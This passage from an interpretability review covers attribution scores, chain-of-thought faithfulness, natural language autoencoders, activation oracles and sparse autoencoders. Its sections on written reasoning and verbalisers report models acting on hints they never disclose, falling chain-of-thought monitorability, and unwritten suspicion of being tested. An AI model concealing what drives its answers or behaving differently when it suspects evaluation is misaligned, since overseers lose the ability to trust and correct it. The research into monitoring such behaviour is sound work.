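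The theorem does not apply to linear models, where these methods identify the weights correctly. The gradient is also reliable for sufficiently small changes, because it doesn't depend on distant reference inputs. For larger changes, a user can run the model many times on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues did this to find the right answers for their experiment, using 20 versions of each example with one input moved up or down by as much as a tenth of its range. Anyone who can query the model can do the same and would then not need the attribution.

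### Equally accurate models

Newer tests have checked whether scores remain reliable across models that predict about equally well. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality. They then changed inputs by a fixed amount to see whether the predictions moved as the SHAP and LIME scores implied.

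| Violations | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked input did not move the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Low-scored input still mattered | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Effects of the top two inputs were not in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The scores were far better than random at telling the most important input from the least, but much worse at measuring how much an input matters. When SHAP gave two models different top inputs, the models usually did not differ in sensitivity as the scores implied, and Spieker and colleagues suspect that the difference often came from the explanation method. Some mismatches may instead reflect a difference in what is measured rather than an error. SHAP measures contributions relative to typical inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues had shown that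 these need not match the effect of slightly changing an input.

When two inputs are strongly correlated, like income and debt-to-income ratio in lending, retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse which one it relies on more. Caraker and colleagues proved that in such cases no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across retraining, and rank every pair of inputs. This is because if two equally good models use the inputs in opposite orders, a ranking that is faithful to both has to change from one to the other. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%.

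One recommendation is to average SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which reduces ranking reversals to below 1% but leaves interchangeable inputs tied. SHAP may have been right about each of the 25 models, in which case the average hides real differences between them. That is fine for a researcher who wants to know what the data support, but a rejected applicant wants to know about the one model that made the decision.

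### Scores for features inside the model

Attribution methods can also score a model's internal features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this for the dictionary features of a sparse autoencoder, using GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained probes on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then computed SHAP scores for 116 features, strengthened each feature inside GPT-2, and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

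The size of a feature's score was weakly related to the size of its effect, with rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 for the two probes. The sign of the score did not predict the direction of the effect (correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero). Scores for individual sentences predicted direction better than scores averaged over many sentences, but the correlations were still low. In another test, the scores were fairly accurate at identifying which features changed when the researchers added a clause expressing a feeling, but close to chance when they deleted the word that expressed the feeling.

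SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects, which is a reason not to treat agreement between methods as evidence of faithfulness. The mismatch with GPT-2 is harder to interpret because SHAP was explaining the probes, and a probe may judge sentiment differently from how the language model chooses its next word. The experiment therefore tests the whole procedure, including the choice of probe, rather than SHAP alone.

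### Using the scores more carefully

One reply is that the scores were only meant for triage. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation. Spieker and colleagues' results support this to some extent, since the top-ranked input usually did matter more than the bottom-ranked one. To confirm a suspected visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) similarly advise computing attributions on images that contain it, for the class it is thought to predict. Changing the cue and rerunning the model then shows whether it matters. Using low scores to rule inputs out is much less safe, because a quarter to a third of the low-scoring inputs in Spieker and colleagues' tests still made a difference.

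Triage also requires scores that are computed correctly. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) found that a version of SHAP for decision trees sometimes gave zero to all 83 inputs of a model that predicts malnutrition in Madagascar, in cases where the model was nearly certain. They took this to mean that the explanation had become uninformative. A numerical fault seems more likely, because SHAP scores should add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference inputs, so they can all be zero only if that difference is zero.

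Another reply is that users should choose the reference distribution, meaning the inputs that supply the filled-in values, to fit their question. To explain why one applicant was rejected when similar applicants were not, it makes sense to compare that applicant with them rather than with an imaginary one whose entries are all zero. This removes some confusion, as in the example of the copied input, but Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem still holds for any reference distribution with some weight outside the range of changes the user cares about.

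Importance scores can also depend on whether the model's output is measured in probabilities or log-odds. Delaunay planted rules in the instructions of small decision models, including some rules that either of two triggers could set off. When both triggers are present, the probability is already near its maximum, so removing one barely lowers it. Log-odds do not flatten out near certainty in the same way. KernelSHAP recovered the interacting triggers in 89% to 100% of cases when it used log-odds, compared with 57% to 82% when it used probabilities.

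### Training a model so that its attributions hold

A more ambitious reply is to train models so that they can be explained. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that post-hoc scores fail because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to respond sensibly when an input is missing. Their team at Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that learns by filling in masked tokens. Since the model sees masks throughout training, replacing a word with a mask gives it a familiar input. This extends Hase and colleagues' remedy for classifiers to the training of a language model.

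The model also has a layer of named concepts just before its output. The score of each possible token is exactly the sum of one contribution from each concept and a remainder that belongs to no concept. A user can therefore see how much each concept contributes and change the output by strengthening or weakening a concept. To train this layer, the team developed a system that labeled more than a trillion tokens of text using a set of over 33,000 concepts.

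Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. In experiments spanning a thousandfold range of training compute, adding the layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through them instead of the remainder.

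These results are strong evidence against the view that interpretability must become harder as models improve. But the guarantees are narrower than the word "interpretable" suggests, and Madsen and colleagues say that they do not cover every neuron or attention head. A concept labeled "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make its name misleading even though its contribution was numerically exact. The input scores measure how much the output changes when one token is masked, so if either of two tokens is enough to produce the answer, both can score zero, even if the model was trained with masked inputs. The method also works best when it shapes training from the start, so it is of little use for explaining a model that another company has already finished.

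## Explanations in words: models' self-reports and translated activations

Readers have to work out for themselves what importance scores mean. Language models can also give explanations in sentences, which are easier to read and therefore easier to believe.

Suppose a model refuses a request. An investigator could read the reasoning the model wrote before refusing, ask it afterwards why it refused, or use a separate tool to translate its activations into English. Any of these might produce the sentence "the request looks like an attempt to get around a safety rule", but what makes the sentence true differs in each case. In the written reasoning, it is faithful if the refusal depended on that consideration and no unmentioned consideration decided the outcome. In the later account, it is true if it matches the earlier computation that led to the refusal. In the tool's description, it is true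 if it matches the network's state at one layer and one position in the text, even if that state didn't affect the refusal.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls this reasoning faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the mechanisms the model uses. Those mechanisms are hard to observe, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

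In one common test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added to the prompt, such as "a professor I know thinks it's C". If the answer changes from B to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. If 50 of 200 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those 50, the disclosure rate is 40%. Some answers would have changed anyway, because models pick their words partly at random, so a careful researcher also repeats the question without the hint.

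Turpin and others reported in 2023 that language models acted on biased hints their reasoning never mentioned, and Chen and others reported the same in 2025 for models trained to reason before answering. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss these results alongside 2023 experiments by Lanham and others, who cut chains of thought short or inserted errors and found that the answer often stayed the same. Together, these studies show that a model's stated reasoning can omit influences on its answer and include steps the answer does not depend on.

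Training models to reason at length seemed to help at first. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without that training, but the study used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning can tell what the model is doing. A model's written reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

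At least one leading model has since become harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, says Astra can do much more without any written reasoning and has much better control over what it writes. It also quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". A September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists monitoring limitations among the reasons not to treat an absence of observed failures as proof of reliability.

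Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a tool that translates a model's activations into text. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the translations showed signs that the model suspected a test in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in ordinary conversations. These figures depend on the accuracy of the translations and on a rule that flags a whole transcript if the translation at any one of 50 sampled positions mentions a test. They suggest that unwritten suspicion exists, but they can't show that it is growing, because they compare situations rather than older and newer models.

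Defenders of written reasoning reply that hint tests are unfairly hard, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out and so has no need to write about it. But if a model can't finish a long calculation or a plan with many steps without writing down intermediate results, a monitor can read those results. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post from the evaluation organisation METR arguing that chains of thought may be highly informative even when they are "unfaithful". In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which used 13 evaluations in 24 environments, monitorability improved as models wrote longer chains of thought.

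This reply works for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. But that set of tasks shrinks as models improve in the way Astra has, by doing more without writing. Monitoring would require testing each new model without its chain of thought to find out which tasks still qualify.

### Asking the model afterwards

A model asked to explain an earlier answer rereads the conversation and writes an explanation that fits it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on these explanations. The model can combine clues in the transcript that it had not combined when it answered, so it may sincerely report a suspicion it formed only when asked. It may also answer dishonestly.

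People have the first of these problems too. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and others asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The experimenters could detect this only because they had recorded the original choice. Psychologists still consider some self-reports useful. Ericsson and Simon, for example, distinguished reports of what someone was attending to during a task, which can be reliable, from explanations of why they decided as they did, which require inference.

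Models do have some access to their own states. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lindsey in which language models could sometimes tell that a researcher was steering them and describe the concept involved. It also cites a study in which models explained their own computations better than a different model could. These results make self-reports worth collecting, but the models detected steering only some of the time, so the evidence is too weak to support any particular report.

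### Natural language autoencoders

An activation verbaliser avoids the need to ask the model about itself, because it works from the activations. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026, is the most developed example. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with an activation h inserted where one token's vector would normally go, and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and outputs a vector ĥ. Training tries to make the two vectors match:

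loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns this by ordinary regression. The verbaliser affects the loss only through the words it samples, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation. Each description gets a higher reward the lower its reconstruction error, and training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

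The loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries, following an instruction to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. During reinforcement learning, a penalty then limited how far the verbaliser's wording drifted from its starting point. Some of the descriptions' style, and possibly some of their content, therefore comes from another model's guesses about what activations hold.

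The team measures reconstruction by the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activation)

The summaries alone gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. At a score of 0.7, the error is still 30% of the error from a constant guess.

To find out whether the descriptions also became more informative, the researchers used five tests where they knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation revealed by the context. Scores on all five improved with training, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tests, so the results show progress during training but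 not that a verbaliser is needed to get the answers.

The researchers also used a smaller Claude model to extract the claims in each description and check them against the text. They found what they call a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names, sources or quotations. Most of the errors were related to the passage, like the king missing from the text about his dynasty, but some were not. For example, the verbaliser claimed that a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

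All of these checks test claims about what was in the text, which a reader can compare with the transcript. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* distinguishes these from claims about the hidden state and claims about the model's whole process, such as what it plans or intends. Safety researchers care most about the last two kinds, but nobody has measured how often verbalisers invent them.

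### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

A description can be false and still allow good reconstruction, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to find the right vector. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an invented description, which links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half may already be enough to locate the activation. If so, deleting the second half would not lower the reward for reconstruction. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reward only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector, regardless of which claim was true.

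In a deletion test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed single claims from descriptions and measured how much this worsened the reconstruction. Removing true claims worsened it more than removing false ones, so the loss favours truth to some extent. But removing false claims worsened it more when they were related to the text, as one would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject. Both trends were noisy, and the team considers the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

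*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether the reconstructor of one publicly released autoencoder could tell correct descriptions of an activation from wrong ones. The reconstructor acted as a judge and was given the real activation, an advantage no human reader has. It picked the correct description over descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the correct description with one claim made false, it picked the original in only 60.2% of 35 cases. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from chance.

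The experiment treats the verbaliser's own description as true. Since verbalisers invent details, some of the "true" claims may have been false, which would pull the result towards 50%. The sample is also small. Still, the method's descriptions never confused one conversation with another but barely distinguished correct details from invented ones, as Šekrst and Geld predicted.

The verbaliser and reconstructor did not develop a private code in which ordinary-looking sentences carried meanings specific to the pair. If they had, rewording a description would have ruined the reconstruction. In the same test, when an uninvolved model reworded the description, the loss was only 2.1% of that from substituting another activation's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found only small losses when they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French.

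### Reading the activation or guessing from the prompt

An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts with a yes or no, and predicting the words just before or after the activations shown. To show the oracle an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, after rescaling it to the same length:

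h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

A user can then ask "Is this a positive sentiment?" or any other question. But as with the Dallas sentence, the oracle could also answer correctly just by working out the original text.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether verbalising a model's activations reveals anything beyond the input text. They used a common benchmark of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to verbalise activations got 64% right on average, and so did the same model without that training when given only the text and the question. With a Mistral model, verbalising got 61% and the text alone got 68%. The team then trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations, and used only the rebuilt text to answer the questions. This did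 about as well as verbalising on most of the question types, so the benchmark had been measuring whether the activations still contained the prompt.

They also built a harder test with fictional people. They trained a target model on these people's biographies, so that it learned each person's country, favourite food and so on, then gave it questions about them. The verbaliser had no access to the biographies, so it would have to get the answers from the target's activations.

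| Biographies the target model learned | Country correct | Favourite food correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the person's name | 72% | 19% |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | 3% | 3% |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0% | 0% |

The verbaliser did well only when a stereotype about the name would have given the answer. When the biographies were shuffled, its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned. In another version, the verbaliser had learned about the invented people and the target had not. The verbaliser was still right between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, when it should have found nothing. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the target had never seen the invented words, so the verbaliser must have supplied them.

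The zero scores are less conclusive, because the activations may not have contained the information in a usable form. Karvonen and colleagues ran their own shuffled version and found that the target models answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy but were close to chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. Their more broadly trained oracles reached about 14% on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for untrained oracles.

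Stronger evidence that oracles can read something beyond the prompt comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Although the word appeared nowhere in the prompt, an oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. The oracle was still wrong about four times in five, and Karvonen and colleagues say that it tends to answer even when its confidence is low.

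*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong and invented specifics when pressed. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attributed part of the vagueness to poor training questions. They replaced these with questions about what a model would write next in its reasoning, where the preceding text did not reveal the answer. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's overall score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

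Bauer and colleagues also showed that an oracle can have information that its answers don't reveal. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. Yet its internal score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher for a sycophantic example than for an ordinary one 83% of the time. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that confidently missed a concept even though a simple linear readout could still find it inside the oracles themselves. These results suggest that an oracle's "No" is poor evidence that something is absent.

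An oracle can also base a made-up answer on the question it is given, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this makes its fabrications harder to spot than those of an unprompted verbaliser. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, in which the tool describes the activation's content before it is given any question.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that doesn't use a second language model and produces a list of words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it shows how much each number near the model's output would change if each number in an intermediate activation changed slightly. Researchers compute it at many positions in many texts and take the average, J. To read an activation h, they compute Jh and convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, as the model does after its last layer.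 Halfway through the sentence about Dallas, they would hope to see "Texas" among the highest-scoring tokens.

Since the lens only multiplies by a fixed matrix, it can't make up a story or draw on its own knowledge of geography. But Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) explain that the original version weights all positions equally, although some have very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. Their revision, the J++ lens, groups similar activations at each layer, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the groups using learned weights. In practice, these weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. The revision also changes how the derivatives are computed and filters out spurious words at the end.

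The result is still a single table per layer, and in preliminary tests it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. But an average over many texts can miss an influence that exists only in unusual contexts. A reader who sees only "Texas" also can't tell whether the model is about to say the word, has just read it or is using it to find a capital. The verbaliser's sentences include this kind of information, but it may be invented.

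### Confirming a description independently

The easiest check is repetition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbaliser on the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims recurring at several positions were more likely to be true. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if it came up at least eight times. This filter kept 19% of the cases, and 94% of those answers were correct, compared with 47% without it. Checking for repetition removes unstable guesses, but it doesn't catch a stereotype that the verbaliser repeats every time.

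A control can show whether the output depends on the activation. Li and colleagues gave a model the same text and question without the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) checks its own readout by swapping in an activation from a different text and seeing whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues also suggest collecting prompts that the target and the verbaliser would answer differently. If the verbaliser then gives the target's answer, that answer can't have come from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

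Interventions go further because they test how the internal state affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbaliser's description suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit mentioned no particular number.

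Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the description captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influences the choice, but point out that the same edit would also affect a stored instruction or a simple leaning towards even numbers. The setup was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

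The most convincing confirmations came from evidence that did not involve the verbaliser. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers looked for a cause and found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separately computed graph of how internal features influenced one another showed the same.

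Evaluation awareness is harder to confirm because nobody can observe what the model believes, so the team varied things that ought to affect it. Descriptions mentioned tests less often when prompts were more realistic, and more often when the researchers steered the model with a direction derived from prompts about testing. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only responds to artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same results. They see this as a general difficulty with using verbalisers for safety. Researchers can check descriptions of ordinary behaviour against training data or other tools, but they have no record for checking descriptions of a hidden goal in a deployed model.

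## Whether extracted features are the model's own units

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes activations with a fixed dictionary of directions, whereas an activation verbaliser can use any words. Because the dictionary is fixed, researchers can count its entries, trace how they influence one another and switch them off. But the SAE is a separate network with its own training objective, and the entries may reflect that objective more than the model.

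### What the objective rewards

Let x be a model's activation at one token. The SAE's encoder turns it into a longer list of numbers, z:

z = f(W·x + b)

Here W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and f sets negative values to zero. Each number in z is the strength of one dictionary entry. The decoder gives each entry j a direction dⱼ and adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant c:

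x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts both parts to minimize

loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ) ]

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more entries are used or as their strengths increase, and λ sets its weight. A newer design, the TopK SAE, replaces the penalty with an encoder that keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

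This objective makes sense if two hypotheses are true. One is superposition, with only a few concepts active at a time. The other is the linear representation hypothesis, that each concept has a direction in activation space and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by how strongly it is present. According to an article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the idea that concepts add together is more important than the idea that each takes up a single dimension. Researchers can adapt most existing work if some concepts need several dimensions, but they have to start again if concepts don't combine linearly.

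Concepts with several dimensions are still hard to represent with an SAE. Suppose a model places the days of the week around a circle. An SAE's dictionary can only cover the circle with separate directions, and there are many ways to choose them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, suggest that SAEs with different starting weights might learn different sets of directions.

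Dictionary entries are the model's own units if they match the directions that the model writes and reads as separate pieces of information. Nobody has a list of those directions for a real language model, so the evidence has to be indirect. If the entries do match, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions should barely change the model's predictions, and training the SAE a second time should produce the same entries. The method should also do much worse on an untrained network, and removing an entry should affect the output in a way that fits its label.

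### What the dictionary leaves out

In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale. An increase in prediction loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because a good model's last improvements take the most computing power. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that the conversion to computing power is hard to do properly, but did not dispute the general point.

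SAEs have improved since 2024, but they still leave a good deal of the activations unexplained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 70B. Outside the one direction in which the activations vary most, the SAEs failed to explain 12% to 33% of the variance. Their dictionaries were small, with four entries per dimension, so larger ones would probably miss less. Delisle and Tan also cite Engels and others, who found that much of the SAE error was linearly predictable from the activation, so the missing part has structure and may include things the model uses.

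A low error would not prove that the entries were right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations for which they knew the correct answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active entries.

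When all 3,200 directions were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (BatchTopK, one of the three, found three). The TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real models, all four explained 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A rarely active direction contributes little to the average error, so training does little to make an SAE learn it, which is a drawback for anyone looking for rare behaviour.

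### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary might have one entry for dogs, while a larger one has separate entries for breeds such as terriers and sheepdogs. Researchers call this feature splitting. Paulo and Belrose cite work in which an SAE trained on another SAE's dictionary broke its entries into more specific ones. Both levels of detail could be real, since concepts often form hierarchies, but the researcher chooses the dictionary's size. If a concept splits in a larger dictionary, its single entry in the smaller one was not evidence that the model treats it as one unit.

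Feature absorption is more troublesome because it leaves a gap in an entry that looks correct. Suppose s is the direction for "starts with S" and t is the direction for the word "short" itself, both of length 1 and at right angles. On other words that start with S, the activation is s (ignoring everything else about those words). On "short", it is s + t. Two dictionaries can both reconstruct these activations perfectly:

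| Dictionary | Entries active on other S words | Entries active on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| s, and t | 1 | 2 |
| s, and s + t | 1 | 1 |

The first is correct, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. Merging has no downside elsewhere, because "short" never occurs without its first letter. The penalty in the formula above adds up strengths instead of counting entries. SAEs usually keep every direction at length 1, so the merged entry needs a strength of √2 (about 1.41), which is still less than the total of 2 for separate entries.

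The encoder can produce this result. If the weights for the first entry are s − t, its strength is 1 on other S words and (s − t)·(s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The loss is therefore lower when the "starts with S" entry is inactive on "short".

A researcher who read the passages that activate this entry most would see only words beginning with S and would label it correctly. But the entry would miss "short" if used as a detector, and removing it to test whether the model uses first letters would leave the first-letter information for "short" in place. Similarly, an entry for deception could fail to activate on a common type of deception that has its own entry.

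One attempted remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so that the general entries have to work without the specific ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, this design recovered slightly more of the moderately common directions but missed some of the most common. The result provides little evidence about absorption, because the directions in their data occurred independently, and absorption requires one concept that always comes with another.

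### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An SAE's entries come in no particular order, so they used an algorithm to match entries across the two SAEs, making the matches as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both.

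For Pythia 160M, a small open model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries each shared 42% of their entries. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 entries each shared 30%. When nine dictionaries were trained for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched entries had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted where it was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The entry it was paired with in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Each training run therefore probably misses meaningful entries that another run would find. Shared entries were easier to interpret on average, but entries with readable labels did not always appear in both dictionaries.

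Absorption does not seem to be the main cause of disagreement between dictionaries, since longer training tends to increase absorption but made the dictionaries more alike. Larger dictionaries agreed less, although one would expect them to agree more if they were approaching a complete list. SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used smaller dictionaries of the older, sparsity-penalty type found that over 90% of entries were shared. But agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because two runs whose training objective rewards merging "short" with its first letter could make the same mistake.

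The disagreement also looks less serious when researchers compare groups of entries. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study in which Gerasimov and others found that individual entries often did not recur, but the subspaces they spanned largely did. The entries that did recur carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. On this evidence, SAEs find roughly the right regions of activation space but divide them somewhat arbitrarily.

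### When one direction dominates

Delisle and Tan found that, in several models, the entries with the greatest effect on the model were less likely than others to reappear in a second run. They ranked entries by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in the second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Because of these values, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied lies along a single direction, p. Suppose an activation contains 10p. A dictionary can rebuild it with one entry that points along p, at strength 10. It can also use two entries that point along p + q and p − q, where q is any direction at right angles to p. At equal strengths, the q parts cancel:

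5(p + q) + 5(p − q) = 10p

TopK SAE training does not favor the first solution as long as the SAE has entries to spare, and there are endless choices of q, so each run can find a different one. If a researcher removes one of the two entries, the q parts no longer cancel, which introduces a large error into the model. The entry looks very important, but most of the damage comes from the broken cancellation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the parts at right angles to p, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models they tested.

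The older sparsity penalty discourages this arrangement, which requires larger total strengths. When the team added such a penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of top-50 entries that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. Removing p from the activations before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share in the affected models to between 73% and 99.5%. Even then, only 44% to 68% of entries across the whole dictionary recurred. The correction stabilizes the top of the ranking, which researchers often use to choose entries for circuits, but leaves most of the instability that Paulo and Belrose described.

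Massive activations also inflate reconstruction scores. The SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but most of that variance lay in one dominant direction, and the SAEs missed 33% of the rest. The Gemma 2 models had less extreme activations, and the most important entries in their SAEs recurred more often than average.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

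In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs much as Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labeled 100 entries per SAE, then used each label to judge which tokens activate that entry. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

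Labels for the noise control did little better than chance. In the larger models, labels for features from random networks scored about as well as labels for features from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and a 2023 study of one-layer models also found a clear difference. Good labels alone are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

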